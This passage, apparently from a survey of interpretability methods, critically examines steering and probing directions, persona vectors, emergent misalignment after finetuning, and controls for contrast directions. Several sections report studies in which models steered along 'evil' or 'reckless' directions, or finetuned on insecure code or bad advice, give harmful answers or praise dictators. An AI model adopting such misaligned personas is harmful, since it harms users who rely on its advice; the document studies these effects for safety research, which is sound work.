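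Adding the shift one layer's increment at a time gave errors between 1.10 and 2.35. Later layers respond to the earlier additions, so the effects accumulate and overshoot.

### Changing the answers

A direction that predicts an answer well may not work well for changing it. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the direction that predicted a concept best differed from the one that steered it best in all six main comparisons. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference of means. LeVi and colleagues steered with the mean shift and the verdict contrast, which are averages of this kind.

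They added the direction to the output of the final layer and asked about 12 neutral objects, such as a piano and a calendar. The strength τ is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the activation's length. With the verdict contrast at τ = 0.3, Gemma changed from "no" to "yes" on 11 objects for the desert and on all 12 for the ocean and Bob. Llama changed on at most 2 objects at this strength, but at τ = 1 it changed on 11 for the desert, 11 for the ocean and 12 for Bob. At τ = 1, Gemma gave no valid answer to the Bob question for 7 objects.

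The mean shift for the desert question changed 2 of Llama's answers at τ = 1. It changed Gemma's only "yes" to a "no" at τ = 0.3. The verdict contrast for prompt injection never made either model call a neutral object malicious, though all of Gemma's answers at τ = 1 were invalid.

The effect was also much weaker outside the yes/no format. When the models wrote freely about neutral objects, steering added words related to the concept in at most 2 of 12 cases. LeVi and colleagues attribute this to the measure, since a change at the readout has to persist through 128 tokens of text to affect a keyword count. But we would also expect this result if the direction mostly meant "yes".

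### The output direction for "yes"

LeVi and colleagues both read and steer at the final layer, where only one step separates the activation from the answer. The model normalises the activation h by dividing it by a positive number and multiplying each coordinate by a learned weight. It then scores every token by taking the dot product of the result with that token's output vector w. The verdict is "yes" when

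(w_yes − w_no) · norm(h) > 0.

Dividing by a positive number can't change the sign. If g is the list of learned weights and o is w_yes − w_no with each coordinate multiplied by the matching entry of g, the condition becomes

o · h > 0.

We can call o the output direction for "yes". The verdict depends only on the sign of the projection of h onto o.

For prompt injection, the activations and the verdicts come from the same instruction, which begins "Answer in yes or no only". Anyone with the model's weights could therefore compute the verdict from the instructed activation without training a probe, apart from details such as whether the model writes "yes" or "Yes". A linear readout with an area of almost 1 existed, but the trained probes reached only 0.602 and 0.657. With thousands of coordinates and fewer than 1,800 prompts, many directions fit the training data, and the probes probably relied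 on ones that did not carry over to a new dataset. Their scores measure how well the probes generalised, but give very little evidence of how strongly the models represent malice.

Steering at the final layer is just as direct, because no later layer can respond to the change. Adding a vector along u with length τ‖h‖ gives a "yes" verdict when

cos(o, h) + τ cos(o, u) > 0.

Suppose cos(o, h) is −0.10 for a piano and cos(o, u) is 0.15. At τ = 0.3, cos(o, h) + τ cos(o, u) is −0.055 and the answer stays "no". At τ = 1, it is 0.05 and the answer becomes "yes". The part of u perpendicular to o, which is 98% of u's squared length, doesn't affect which of the two words scores higher, though it can raise a third word's score above both, as probably happened when Gemma broke down.

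The verdict contrast is very likely to have a positive cosine with o. Sorting inputs by verdict separates those with positive o · m(Q‖p) from those with negative values, so the contrast of instructed activations must point towards "yes". The contrast of shifts also subtracts the difference between the uninstructed activations, but there is little reason for a bare "camel" to favour "yes" more than a bare "piano" does. The positive cosine is even less certain for the object questions, because their directions come from prompts without the words "Answer in yes or no only". A strong enough dose should still turn "no" into "yes", whether or not the direction represents anything about deserts.

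The same formula explains why the mean shift did so little. The shift is averaged over all the inputs, most of which get a "no", so it has no tendency to point towards "yes". The formula also offers another explanation for the failure on prompt injection. LeVi and colleagues conclude that the model's "no" is more entrenched there, which would mean that cos(o, h) is strongly negative. But cos(o, u) may instead be small, because malicious and harmless prompts also differ in topic, length and style, and the contrast includes all of these differences. Measuring both cosines would distinguish the two explanations.

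### Which controls would separate "desert" from "yes"

The quickest check would be to steer with o alone at the same length, then remove o from the verdict contrast and see whether any answers still change. Steering at an earlier layer would test whether the direction also affects the computation that leads to the answer. Using different answer words, such as "true" and "false", would show whether the effect depends on the word "yes". Another test would be to add the desert direction while asking about the ocean. If the model then said that there are pianos in the ocean too, the direction would mostly be one for answering "yes".

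LeVi and colleagues' appendix has none of these. Its one control for this kind of alternative explanation projects the activations for objects without the question onto the Bob direction. The projections are small and negative, so the objects alone don't explain the Bob result, but the control doesn't test whether "yes" does.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, compared steering with and without the output direction on a related problem. They switched models from one software tool to another, e.g. from a weather lookup to a hotel booking, by adding the difference between the mean activations for the two tools. Then they removed the part of this vector that lies along the new tool's output direction and so directly raises the score of its name. At the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the success rate across 30 tool pairs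 from 97% to 20%, and removing the output directions of all the listed tools cut it to zero. At layer 18, a little past the middle, the success rate stayed at 87% after either removal.

In the last layer, the removed part made up only 7% to 17% of the vector's length. When Wu and colleagues scaled this part up to the full length, it alone switched 93% of the pairs on Llama. This is strong evidence that steering at the last layer can work mainly through a small output component, and that the same kind of vector works differently in the middle of the network. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) also found that in Llama-3.1-8B, steering at most layers changed the final activation in similar ways, but steering at the last layer changed it differently.

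Some steering vectors do pass such a test. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studied a vector that makes models backtrack while reasoning, and found that it does more than make words associated with backtracking more likely.

Two studies have run the test with unrelated questions. Lindsey added concept directions while asking Claude Opus 4.1 yes/no questions that it normally answers "no", and the rate of "yes" did not rise. Lederman and Mahowald repeated this with 20 questions on two large open models. Qwen3-235B said "yes" noticeably more often only when asked whether it had a special interest in fruits (22.7%), and Llama-3.1-405B only when asked whether snakes have eyelids (11.2%). These results don't show whether the verdict contrast would pass this test, because neither study built its directions by sorting inputs by "yes" and "no".

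Moving to an earlier layer would not fully remove the problem. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that many directions for correctness or safety follow how probable the model finds each answer. They trained probes to tell correct answers from wrong ones, using either pairs in which the model preferred the correct answer or pairs in which it preferred the wrong one. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the first kind of probe chose better than a ranking by probability on the same held-out questions, and the second kind chose worse. Probes trained only on pairs of wrong answers, with the model's preferred one marked, still learned to pick correct answers. On a set of science questions, one of them did so 78.0% of the time with Qwen2.5-7B, against 50.0% for the ranking.

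Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in steering. They built a vector from correct minus wrong answers and added it around the middle of Gemma-3-4B. It gave more help to whichever answer the model already preferred, whether correct or wrong. Because MAG sorts by verdict, the same confusion is likely at any layer, so an earlier readout would still need the reversed question or new answer words.

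### The Bob question

The context test is the best reply to this criticism. Its instruction describes Bob, a 43-year-old from Arizona who travelled to Egypt and rode a desert animal, and then asks "Could it be" followed by the object. A camel fits and a lizard doesn't, although both live in deserts, so the model has to combine several facts.

If the verdict contrasts for Bob and the desert both represented only "yes", they would point the same way. Their cosine was −0.04 on Llama, almost a right angle, and 0.47 on Gemma. Both directions predicted the verdicts on objects not used to calculate them, with areas under the curve of 0.91 and 0.87 on Llama and 0.84 and 0.92 on Gemma.

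The right angle between the Bob and desert directions on Llama rules out the simplest version of the criticism. If both directions had the same cosine a with o, the cosine between them would be at least 2a² − 1, so a could be at most 0.69. But the criticism could hold with a much smaller a. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a component with 7% to 17% of the vector's length was crucial at the last layer. If two directions each have a cosine of 0.15 with o, that shared component adds only 0.15² ≈ 0.02 to the cosine between them, and small differences in their other components can easily cancel it. The Bob and desert directions can therefore be nearly orthogonal and still change answers through the same "yes" component.

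Noise may also have made the angle larger. Llama output "yes" for only 8 objects in Bob's case, and an average of so few vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions contains a lot of chance variation, which pushes cosines towards zero. The desert and ocean directions had a cosine of 0.43 on Llama, even though the two groups of objects don't overlap. A shared "yes" would produce this similarity, but so would a common difference between natural things and things like passports and trumpets.

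The evidence that the Bob direction captures the story is also mixed. On Llama, the camel scored 31.5 higher than the lizard along the Bob direction, but 73.4 higher along the desert direction, where the two should have scored alike. On Gemma, the gap was larger along the Bob direction (22,737) than along the desert direction (3,491). LeVi and colleagues therefore don't claim that this separation is unique to the Bob direction. The test shows that different questions leave different traces at the readout point, but not that these traces, rather than the part they share, change the answers.

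### Choosing training data

LeVi and colleagues' last experiment, which doesn't depend on steering, is about choosing training data for a prompt-injection classifier. In each of 50 trials, they drew ten datasets as the starting pool, one as the target and six as candidates. They ranked the candidates by similarity, then compared that ranking with the actual gain in accuracy on the target. They used 500 new prompts per dataset.

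Using their best combination of three similarity scores, LeVi and colleagues picked the most useful candidate in 18 of 19 trials, where random choice would succeed one time in six. The scores compare the prompts that the model classifies as malicious in one dataset with those it classifies as malicious in another, and do the same for harmless prompts. They therefore require the model to give both verdicts, which excluded the other 31 trials. This requirement may also have made some of the 19 easier, because dropping candidates with only one verdict leaves fewer to choose from, although LeVi and colleagues describe all 19 as six-way choices.

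They also picked the winning combination from 220 triples by its performance on those same 19 trials. If every triple really had a 70% chance of choosing correctly, each would have about a 1% chance of getting 18 or more out of 19 right, so we would expect two or three of the 220 to do so if they were independent. They overlap, so this is only a rough guide. LeVi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point out that the six best triples had the same structure, which suggests that more than luck was involved.

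Over all 50 trials, the best pair of scores gave the correct choice 31 times. This is far better than chance, but it should be compared with results from activations that involve no instruction. LeVi and colleagues' main baseline, the cosine between average activations, was almost unrelated to the gains. Linear CKA, which compares how two datasets spread out in activation space, gave the correct choice 26 times on the same plain activations. The instruction and the second score together therefore added five correct choices, though the pair was again selected on the same trials used to test it. The method may be useful here, but it needs a test on trials that weren't used to choose the scores.

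### Instructions that change free text

The effects of instruction shifts are more convincing when the output is a whole text rather than one of two words. Stolfo and colleagues added each mean shift at a single layer to the activations for requests without the instruction. For format instructions, they set the strength separately for each activation so that the activation's projection onto the direction matched the average projection when the instruction was present. They tested Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Mistral 7B.

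On 163 format tasks, the models met the requirement about 10% of the time by accident and about 30% of the time with steering. With a written instruction, they met it 60% to 90% of the time, though steering alone did better than the written instruction on two models for writing in lowercase or capitals. Combining the written instruction with the steering vector helped noticeably on two of the four models.

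Length is harder to explain by output directions, since no single word makes an answer short. A vector for conciseness, added at layer 12 of Phi-3, shortened one film plot from 324 words to 228, 203, 81 and 23 as its strength increased. When the prompts also set a maximum length, the vector made the model more likely to stay within it at every limit from one to five sentences.

Vectors from only 20 requests to include a word made the models use it more often, but vectors from requests to avoid a word often had the opposite of the intended effect. Stolfo and colleagues found that the vector for avoiding "fish" raised the scores of "fish", "aqu" and "marine", and the one for "Europe" promoted "Europe" and "European". The shift reflected the topic of the instruction but apparently not its negation. Subtracting the vector for including the word worked better. In MAG, a mean shift for "Is this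 prompt malicious?" could likewise be mostly about malice as a topic.

Other failures come from averaging. When the instruction was to end with a particular sentence, that sentence differed from prompt to prompt, so averaging lost it. Steering did not improve results at any layer in any of the four models when the instruction was to answer only with set phrases for yes, no or maybe. In some cases the vectors pushed the model so strongly towards related tokens that it repeated a character over and over. Steering generally lowered the quality of answers slightly, about as much as adding the written instruction to the prompt did.

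Vectors from the chat versions of Gemma 2 also steered the base versions, and for the 2B model they worked better than the base model's own vectors. The base model can apparently use a representation of the instruction that it doesn't form well by itself.

### Instructions and examples of the same task

A prompt can also specify a task through examples. The correct answer to both "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:" and "Map a country to its capital: Egypt" is "Cairo". In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) used about 50 simple tasks to compare what happens inside the model when it is given examples and when it is given an instruction.

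To find the attention heads that matter most when a task is given as an instruction, the researchers recorded each head's average output at the last token when the model did the task correctly. They then replaced the instruction with an uninformative text, inserted one head's recorded output, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. For tasks given as examples, the uninformative text was a list of examples with the answers shuffled. The "function vector" for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the 20 heads that raised this probability most. When the prompt contained no instruction, adding the instruction vectors a third of the way through the network raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

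In Llama-3.1-8B, only 4 of the 20 heads for instructions were also among the 20 for examples, and in Llama-3.2-3B, 7 were. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone, but in some models adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention. The two mechanisms are not completely separate, since the heads for instructions were also fairly useful for building vectors from examples. The heads for examples were less useful for building vectors from instructions.

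Davidson and colleagues note that their method didn't find a common representation, but that this doesn't prove none exists. Still, an instruction shift probably records how a model represents a task stated in words, and a direction built from that shift may miss the same task when the model infers it from examples.

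## Contrasting role prompts, and how far the result depends on the recipe

An instruction can give a model a character as well as a task. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) turns a short description of a trait, such as evil or sycophancy, into a direction by comparing a model playing the trait with the same model playing its opposite. MAG uses one activation from just before the answer, whereas a persona vector comes from activations on the answer, so it can reflect the model's word choices as well as its behaviour.

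### From a description to a vector

The researcher only has to describe the trait, because a language model writes the rest of the material. In the steps below, the numbers of prompts and questions come from the account of the original pipeline in *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026), and the cut-offs for the trait come from *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026).

1. A language model writes five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation). One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other for its opposite. The model also writes 20 questions that give the trait a chance to show.
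2. The model under study answers every question under all ten prompts, which gives 200 answers.
3. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Answers to the trait prompts stay in if they score at least 50 for the trait, and answers to the opposite prompts stay in if they score below 50. Incoherent answers drop out.
4. For each remaining answer a, the researcher averages the activations at one layer over all the tokens of the answer, which gives a vector h̄(a).
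5. The persona vector is the difference between the two group means:

v = (mean of h̄(a) over the trait answers) − (mean of h̄(a) over the opposite answers).

Chen and colleagues use the layer where the vector steers best. Izawa and colleagues report that Chen's group tried every fourth layer and chose layer 20 for most traits in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B. Among later studies, *Neural Transparency* (2025) collected 400 answers instead of 200, and *Persona Matters* (2026) used a layer halfway through the model for every trait.

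The answers are labelled by a judge model instead of a person. The system prompt gives each answer a provisional label, and the judge discards the answers that don't fit it, using a rubric that defines the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the means of the two remaining groups.

The judge's influence depends on how many answers it rejects. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) adapted the pipeline to the base version of OLMo-3-7B, which has had no chat training. The filter passed 72% of the pairs generated with one style of prompt but only 14% of those generated with another, so the second style's "evil" vector came from a small and probably unusual part of what the model wrote.

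They also repeated the extraction with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge instead of GPT-4.1-mini. For each of four traits, the vectors from the two judges had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93, so the choice of judge mattered little. Both judges used the same rubric, though, so this doesn't test the rubric's definition of evil. Human raters agreed with the judge in 91% of comparisons, but these were easy cases because each compared an answer the judge had scored below 20 with one it had scored above 70. People and judges are more likely to disagree near the filter's cut-off of 50.

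### What the vectors predicted about finetuning

Finetuning is further training on a smaller dataset, and it can change a model's character in ways you wouldn't expect from the dataset. For example, a model finetuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code may praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Chen and colleagues reported a strong correlation between how far finetuning moved a model's activations along a persona vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait, according to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026). They also used the vectors to screen data before training. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method compares the activations on a training example with the base model's own activations along the persona vector. A large difference flags the example as likely to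 induce the trait, and the method caught some examples that language-model filters missed. *Concept Influence* (2026) found that combining such vectors with gradients, which measure how each example would change the model's weights, identified the responsible data more accurately.

One direction could plausibly predict the effects of several datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared three copies of Qwen2.5-14B, finetuned one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Their activations had moved in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 for matched random changes to the model.

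The correlations are weaker evidence about any particular trait. As Nadaf points out, Chen and colleagues found that negative traits tend to change together. A dataset that makes a model more evil may also make it more sycophantic, so the "evil" vector could predict evil behaviour by measuring a general shift towards negative traits. Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to predict a trait from the activations on a prompt, before the model answered. Those correlations came mostly from distinguishing between types of prompt, and were weaker among prompts of the same type.

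### The same answer under two prompts

The main confound in a persona vector is that the two groups of answers contain different words. A model playing an evil character might advise keeping a neighbour's lost wallet, while one playing a kind character would advise returning it. Whatever the model represents about its own character, its activations on these answers would differ because one is about theft. Steering along a direction for "text about harming people" would also make a model write evil answers, and finetuning on harmful data would also move the model along that direction. Neither steering nor the correlation with finetuning can therefore distinguish that direction from one for an evil character.

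To separate the two parts, let h̄(s, a) be the average activation over answer a when it follows system prompt s. Let s₊ and s₋ be the two prompts, and a₊ and a₋ the answers the model gave under them. Then

h̄(s₊, a₊) − h̄(s₋, a₋) = [h̄(s₊, a₊) − h̄(s₋, a₊)] + [h̄(s₋, a₊) − h̄(s₋, a₋)].

The first bracket is the effect of changing the prompt alone, and the second is the effect of changing the words alone. The pipeline measures only their sum.

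Measuring the effect of the prompt alone requires teacher forcing, which means feeding a model the tokens of an existing text instead of letting it generate its own. *Persona Vectors in Games* uses teacher forcing, but with a different answer for each prompt, so the words still differ. Nadaf's contrastive teacher forcing uses the same answer after both prompts. The model first answers a question under a neutral system prompt that describes no speaker. Nadaf then feeds this answer back to the model, once after a prompt describing "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once after a prompt describing a cautious and helpful writer. A check on the token identifiers confirms that the two answers are identical. For each prompt, Nadaf averages the activations over the answer's tokens, then subtracts one average from the other. This step needs no judge, because there are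 no answers to sort.

Nadaf used 12 pairs of prompts in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. The differences within pairs, taken at 24 layers, gave a four-dimensional subspace for each domain, which captures more variation than a single vector. Nadaf measured the overlap between two subspaces as the average squared cosine of the angles between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The overlap between domains averaged 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

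Above-chance overlap is weak evidence here, because the prompts describe the writers in similar terms in every domain. Subspaces for style, built from contrasts such as formal and casual, overlapped even more (0.801). Comparing the shared "reckless" subspace with the shared style subspace is more informative. Their overlap was 0.182, so about 82% of the "reckless" subspace lay outside the style one. The method therefore found something other than a change of style, though some style was mixed in.

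Even when the answers are identical, the prompts contain different words and may differ in length, and both differences can affect later tokens through attention. Nadaf recorded the average gap in length but didn't remove its effect. The neutral answer may also fit one prompt better than the other. For example, one would expect sensible medical advice from the cautious writer, so after the reckless prompt the model may represent a mismatch between the description and the text. Repeating the extraction with a reckless answer after both prompts would test this, because the mismatch would then follow the cautious prompt.

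Even without these problems, the difference would show only that the model encodes the description of the writer, not that the description affects its behaviour. Nadaf therefore tested behaviour by adding the subspace to the original model's activations. As the strength increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers.

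Nadaf also removed the subspace from the activations throughout finetuning on bad advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the removal may have left it unable to represent any bad character. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after finetuning, misalignment fell by about a third. The results come from one model, and they are stronger evidence that the subspace can produce misalignment than that a misaligned model depends on it.

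### Three "evil" vectors

The same trait can also give different vectors when researchers elicit it in different ways. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted "evil" vectors from OLMo-3-7B using three kinds of text: descriptions of a character called Alex and a hypothetical situation, dialogues that stopped just before Alex's next line, and narrations with a request to continue the story. The cosine similarity between any two of these vectors was below 0.5, both in this model and in Apertus-8B.

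Yet all three vectors could steer the model. The table shows how much steering raised the judge's evil score for OLMo-3-7B, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without steering, the scores were between 1 and 2.

| Source of the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on narrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogues | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Narrations | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

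Only the rise of 3.7 could plausibly be chance (p = 0.064). On dialogues, the narration vector did better than the dialogue vector, so a vector doesn't necessarily work best on the kind of text it came from.

A cosine just below 0.5 is well above chance, though far from a match. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Suppose each of the three vectors is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, with all these parts orthogonal to one another. If the vectors have equal lengths and their cosines are 0.45, the shared part accounts for 45% of each vector's squared length. Steering could then work mainly through the shared part, and the rest could reflect the kind of text used.

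The steered answers suggest that the separate parts matter too. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the answers into four kinds of evil: harm as a means to an end, harm in response to a wounded ego, harm for an ideal, and sadism. Harm as a means to an end was the most common kind for every vector, but the dialogue vector produced more harm for an ideal and very little sadism, while the description vector produced more harm from wounded egos. "Evil" may therefore cover several related features.

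In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found similar disagreement with a simpler method. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours. Their seven recipes differed in whether the prompt contained the answer, an instruction, or five worked examples. Vectors built from the same questions with different recipes had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no recipe produced vectors that steered clearly better than the others.

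Sampling noise can't explain the differences between recipes. When Braun and colleagues resampled 200 to 500 examples under a single recipe, the vectors had cosines above 0.99. With only 5 to 30 examples, the vectors varied so much that they hid the differences between recipes. A vector can therefore stay almost the same when a researcher resamples a large dataset, yet still depend heavily on the prompt format.

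Two recipes sometimes produce similar directions. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) built a persona vector for the assistant character that had a cosine similarity of 0.831 with the Assistant Axis, a direction from earlier work. However, the paper took its opposite characters from the far end of that axis, which explains some of the agreement.

### Whether behaviour can single out a direction

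Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that no amount of steering can show that a vector is the only one for its trait. In their setup, a researcher can read and change the activations at one layer and observe the outputs. Two vectors are equivalent if adding either one gives the same outputs for every prompt at every strength.

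They prove that, under three assumptions, every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents that point in other directions. The assumptions are that the later layers respond smoothly to changes in the activation, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out different degrees of the trait, and that steering has at least some effect on the outputs.

The argument relies on directions that later layers ignore. For a small change, adding αv to the activation on prompt x changes the scores of the possible next tokens by roughly

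α J(x) v,

where J(x) is a matrix that records how sensitive each token's score is to each coordinate. If J(x)v₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then J(x)(v + v₀) = J(x)v, so adding v₀ makes no difference to the outputs.

Suppose that activations have three coordinates and that later layers ignore the third. The vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) then have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is only 5 / (√5 × √30), or about 0.41. Two recipes could produce vectors this different just because one vector has a nonzero third coordinate.

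The proof has gaps, though. v + v₀ is equivalent to v on every prompt only if v₀ has no effect on later layers for any prompt. J(x) changes with the prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have one on another, and the assumption of varied prompts makes this more likely. The assumptions also don't guarantee that any such direction exists. A model with about 4,000 coordinates and 50,000 possible tokens has many more scores than coordinates, so every direction could affect at least one score.

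Venkatesh and Kurapath respond that outputs vary in far fewer ways than one would expect from these numbers, which should leave many directions with very little effect. That is plausible, but it only shows that different vectors can have nearly the same effect for small changes, which falls short of exact equivalence at every strength. Venkatesh and Kurapath also argue that one could transform the activations and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate. But this produces a different model with the same behaviour, so it doesn't provide a second equivalent vector for the original model.

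Their experiments add little support. They computed vectors for formality, politeness and humour in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B from 50 pairs of prompts each. They then added a random component at right angles to each vector and compared the text produced with the original and changed vectors on 100 new prompts. A program scored the text by counting marker words and other stylistic features. The average difference in scores was 0.08 standard deviations on Qwen and 0.10 on Llama, both below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference.

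According to the paper, the random component was sized to keep the changed vector about as long as v. Adding a component at right angles always makes a vector longer, so this description, taken literally, means that the component was tiny and the two vectors were almost identical. The comparison is a real test if the sum was rescaled instead, but the paper doesn't mention rescaling.

They also steered with the random component alone, and this was 95.6% to 101.5% as effective as v. According to the theorem, it should have had no effect by itself, because later layers don't use it. The simplest explanation is that neither v nor the random component moved the scores far from their usual level. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' experiments, which used stronger steering and a judge model, random directions had almost no effect.

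The theorem would not explain the "evil" vectors in any case, because equivalent vectors would produce the same outputs, and those vectors produced different kinds of evil. Still, successful steering gives no information about the parts of a vector that later layers barely use. A researcher who interprets the whole vector, for example by measuring its cosine similarity to another trait's vector, may be interpreting those parts.

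A finetuning result gives another reason to doubt that each trait has only one direction. Chen and colleagues tried penalising changes along a persona vector during finetuning, but Nadaf reports that this failed because the model came to represent the trait along other directions.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also list four conditions under which a researcher could recover a unique direction, though not its length. They take the conditions from results in statistics and signal processing and don't test them on language models.

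- The traits vary independently of one another, do not follow a normal distribution, and combine linearly in the activations. Independent component analysis can then separate them.
- The true direction has only a few nonzero coordinates, and the researcher observes its effects on many outputs.
- The researcher observes the same trait in several settings where the accidental correlations change but the trait does not.
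- The direction at one layer has a known relation to the direction at the next, so that each layer limits what the others can be.

The first condition is doubtful for the traits in this section, since negative traits tend to be correlated. The second is unlikely to hold for raw activations, because a single coordinate usually mixes several properties. It may hold for the entries of a learned dictionary. The third is the easiest to approximate, because a researcher can extract a vector from each of several kinds of text and keep what the vectors have in common.

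### Which inputs and models a vector works on

An average steering effect can hide many failures. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, every recipe moved the average answer in the intended direction, but about a third of individual answers moved the other way. This share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour.

These failures were partly predictable from the activations before steering. Steering had larger effects and backfired less often when the activation differences between paired prompts pointed in directions similar to the average difference. It also worked better when the positive and negative examples separated clearly along the vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that both measures were statistically significant predictors of reliability.

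Both measures take little work, but they can't detect a confound present in every pair, such as an answer letter that always stands for the behaviour.

Reliability also varies between models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They did not test persona vectors. The effects of two of the methods, function vectors and the closely related task vectors, varied widely between models, even though they searched every layer for the best place to add the vector.

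The third method, DoLa, compares the token probabilities at different layers to favour factual answers. Its original study had tested only the first Llama family. With DoLa, a 7-billion-parameter Llama gave the right answer the highest probability on 32% of TruthfulQA questions, up from 26%. Most of the other models did not improve, and the largest Qwen 2 model fell from 44% to 39%. These results don't measure how often persona vectors fail, but they show that a method that works on one or two models may not work on others.

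Strong steering can also damage the text without affecting scores on standard benchmarks. Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with vectors for six traits. Increasing a trait made the answers incoherent at lower strengths than suppressing it did. But scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by no more than half a percentage point for all traits except hallucination, even at strengths where the answers were incoherent. A steering experiment therefore has to measure coherence directly.

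Izawa and colleagues suspected that ordinary persona vectors carried unrelated information along with the trait. They found three attention heads in a single layer of each model that contributed most to the persona, and steered only those. This changed the trait with much less loss of coherence, which fits their suspicion.

### Tests for a contrast direction

The most basic control adds random directions of the same length at the same layer, which shows how much of the vector's effect comes from disturbance alone. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also recomputed each vector after randomly swapping the positive and negative labels on the same answers. This control is stricter because the shuffled vector comes from the same text and differs only in how the answers are labelled. The real vectors had effects 3 to 10 times as large as those of either control. For sycophancy, the controls mostly lowered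 the score.

Random controls are less informative for ablation. A random direction usually carries little of a model's activity, so removing it changes little, whichever trait is being studied. Nadaf matched the random subspace on its number of directions but not on how much of the activations it accounted for, and notes that a control matched on the latter is still missing. A better control would be a direction that carries as much activity as the one under study but has an unrelated meaning.

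The vector should also work on prompts that weren't used to build it. Testing on new questions is not enough if the system prompts are reused. Izawa and colleagues tested on 20 new questions but reused the trait and neutral system prompts. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used new questions with no instruction about character, so the vector had to produce the trait by itself. Changing the language is a harder test. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, persona vectors from languages with plenty of training text had an average cosine of 0.918 with the English vector, compared with 0.713 for languages with little.

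Researchers can test the vector on a different answer format to check whether it represents the trait or only the answers that expressed it. Braun and colleagues tested only multiple-choice answers, as did *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), which recommends testing other formats too. Free text is the obvious test for a vector built from multiple-choice answers. A persona vector already comes from free text, so it could be tested on a choice with consequences, such as whether to delete a user's files.

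Questionnaires are a poor way to test a steering vector because they rely on the model's description of itself. *PERSONA* (2026) gave steered models a personality questionnaire and found that their scores rose almost in proportion to the strength of the vector, with correlations above 0.9 for most traits. This may show only that the vector changes how the models describe themselves.

The last test is to extract the direction again with a second recipe, such as one that uses dialogues instead of descriptions, or identical answers instead of generated ones. A high cosine similarity between the two directions would be good evidence that the recipe contributed little, provided that the two recipes don't share prompts or select examples in the same way. If the similarity is low, the researcher can split the vectors into a common part and two remainders, scale all three to the same length, and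 steer the model with each. If only the common part produces the trait, the remainders probably come from the recipes. If the remainders also produce it, in different forms, the description of the trait probably covers more than one feature.

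## Probes trained on labels and probes trained on consistency

Instruction shifts and persona vectors come from differences that a researcher creates in the prompt. The more common way to find a feature is to train a probe on labelled examples. Contrast-consistent search trains a similar probe without labels, using only the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be correct answers to the same question.

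### Training a linear probe

A linear probe takes an activation h and returns a probability,

p = σ(θ · h + b),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The vector θ is a direction, and b sets the score at which the probe switches from no to yes. In logistic regression, the researcher records activations on labelled examples and adjusts θ and b until examples with the property get high probabilities and the others get low ones. The researcher then tests the probe on examples kept out of training.

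*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical case. Bürger and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on statements labelled true or false and trained a classifier on the activations and labels. After some preprocessing, the classifier used layer 12 to identify unambiguous truths and falsehoods in a test set with 94% accuracy.

With labels, a researcher can choose which concept to probe for and measure the probe's error rate. On a test set of 400 statements, for example, an accuracy of 94% would have a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. But someone has to choose the concept first, even when the model's own answers serve as labels, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that building a dataset for a single concept can take a lot of human effort.

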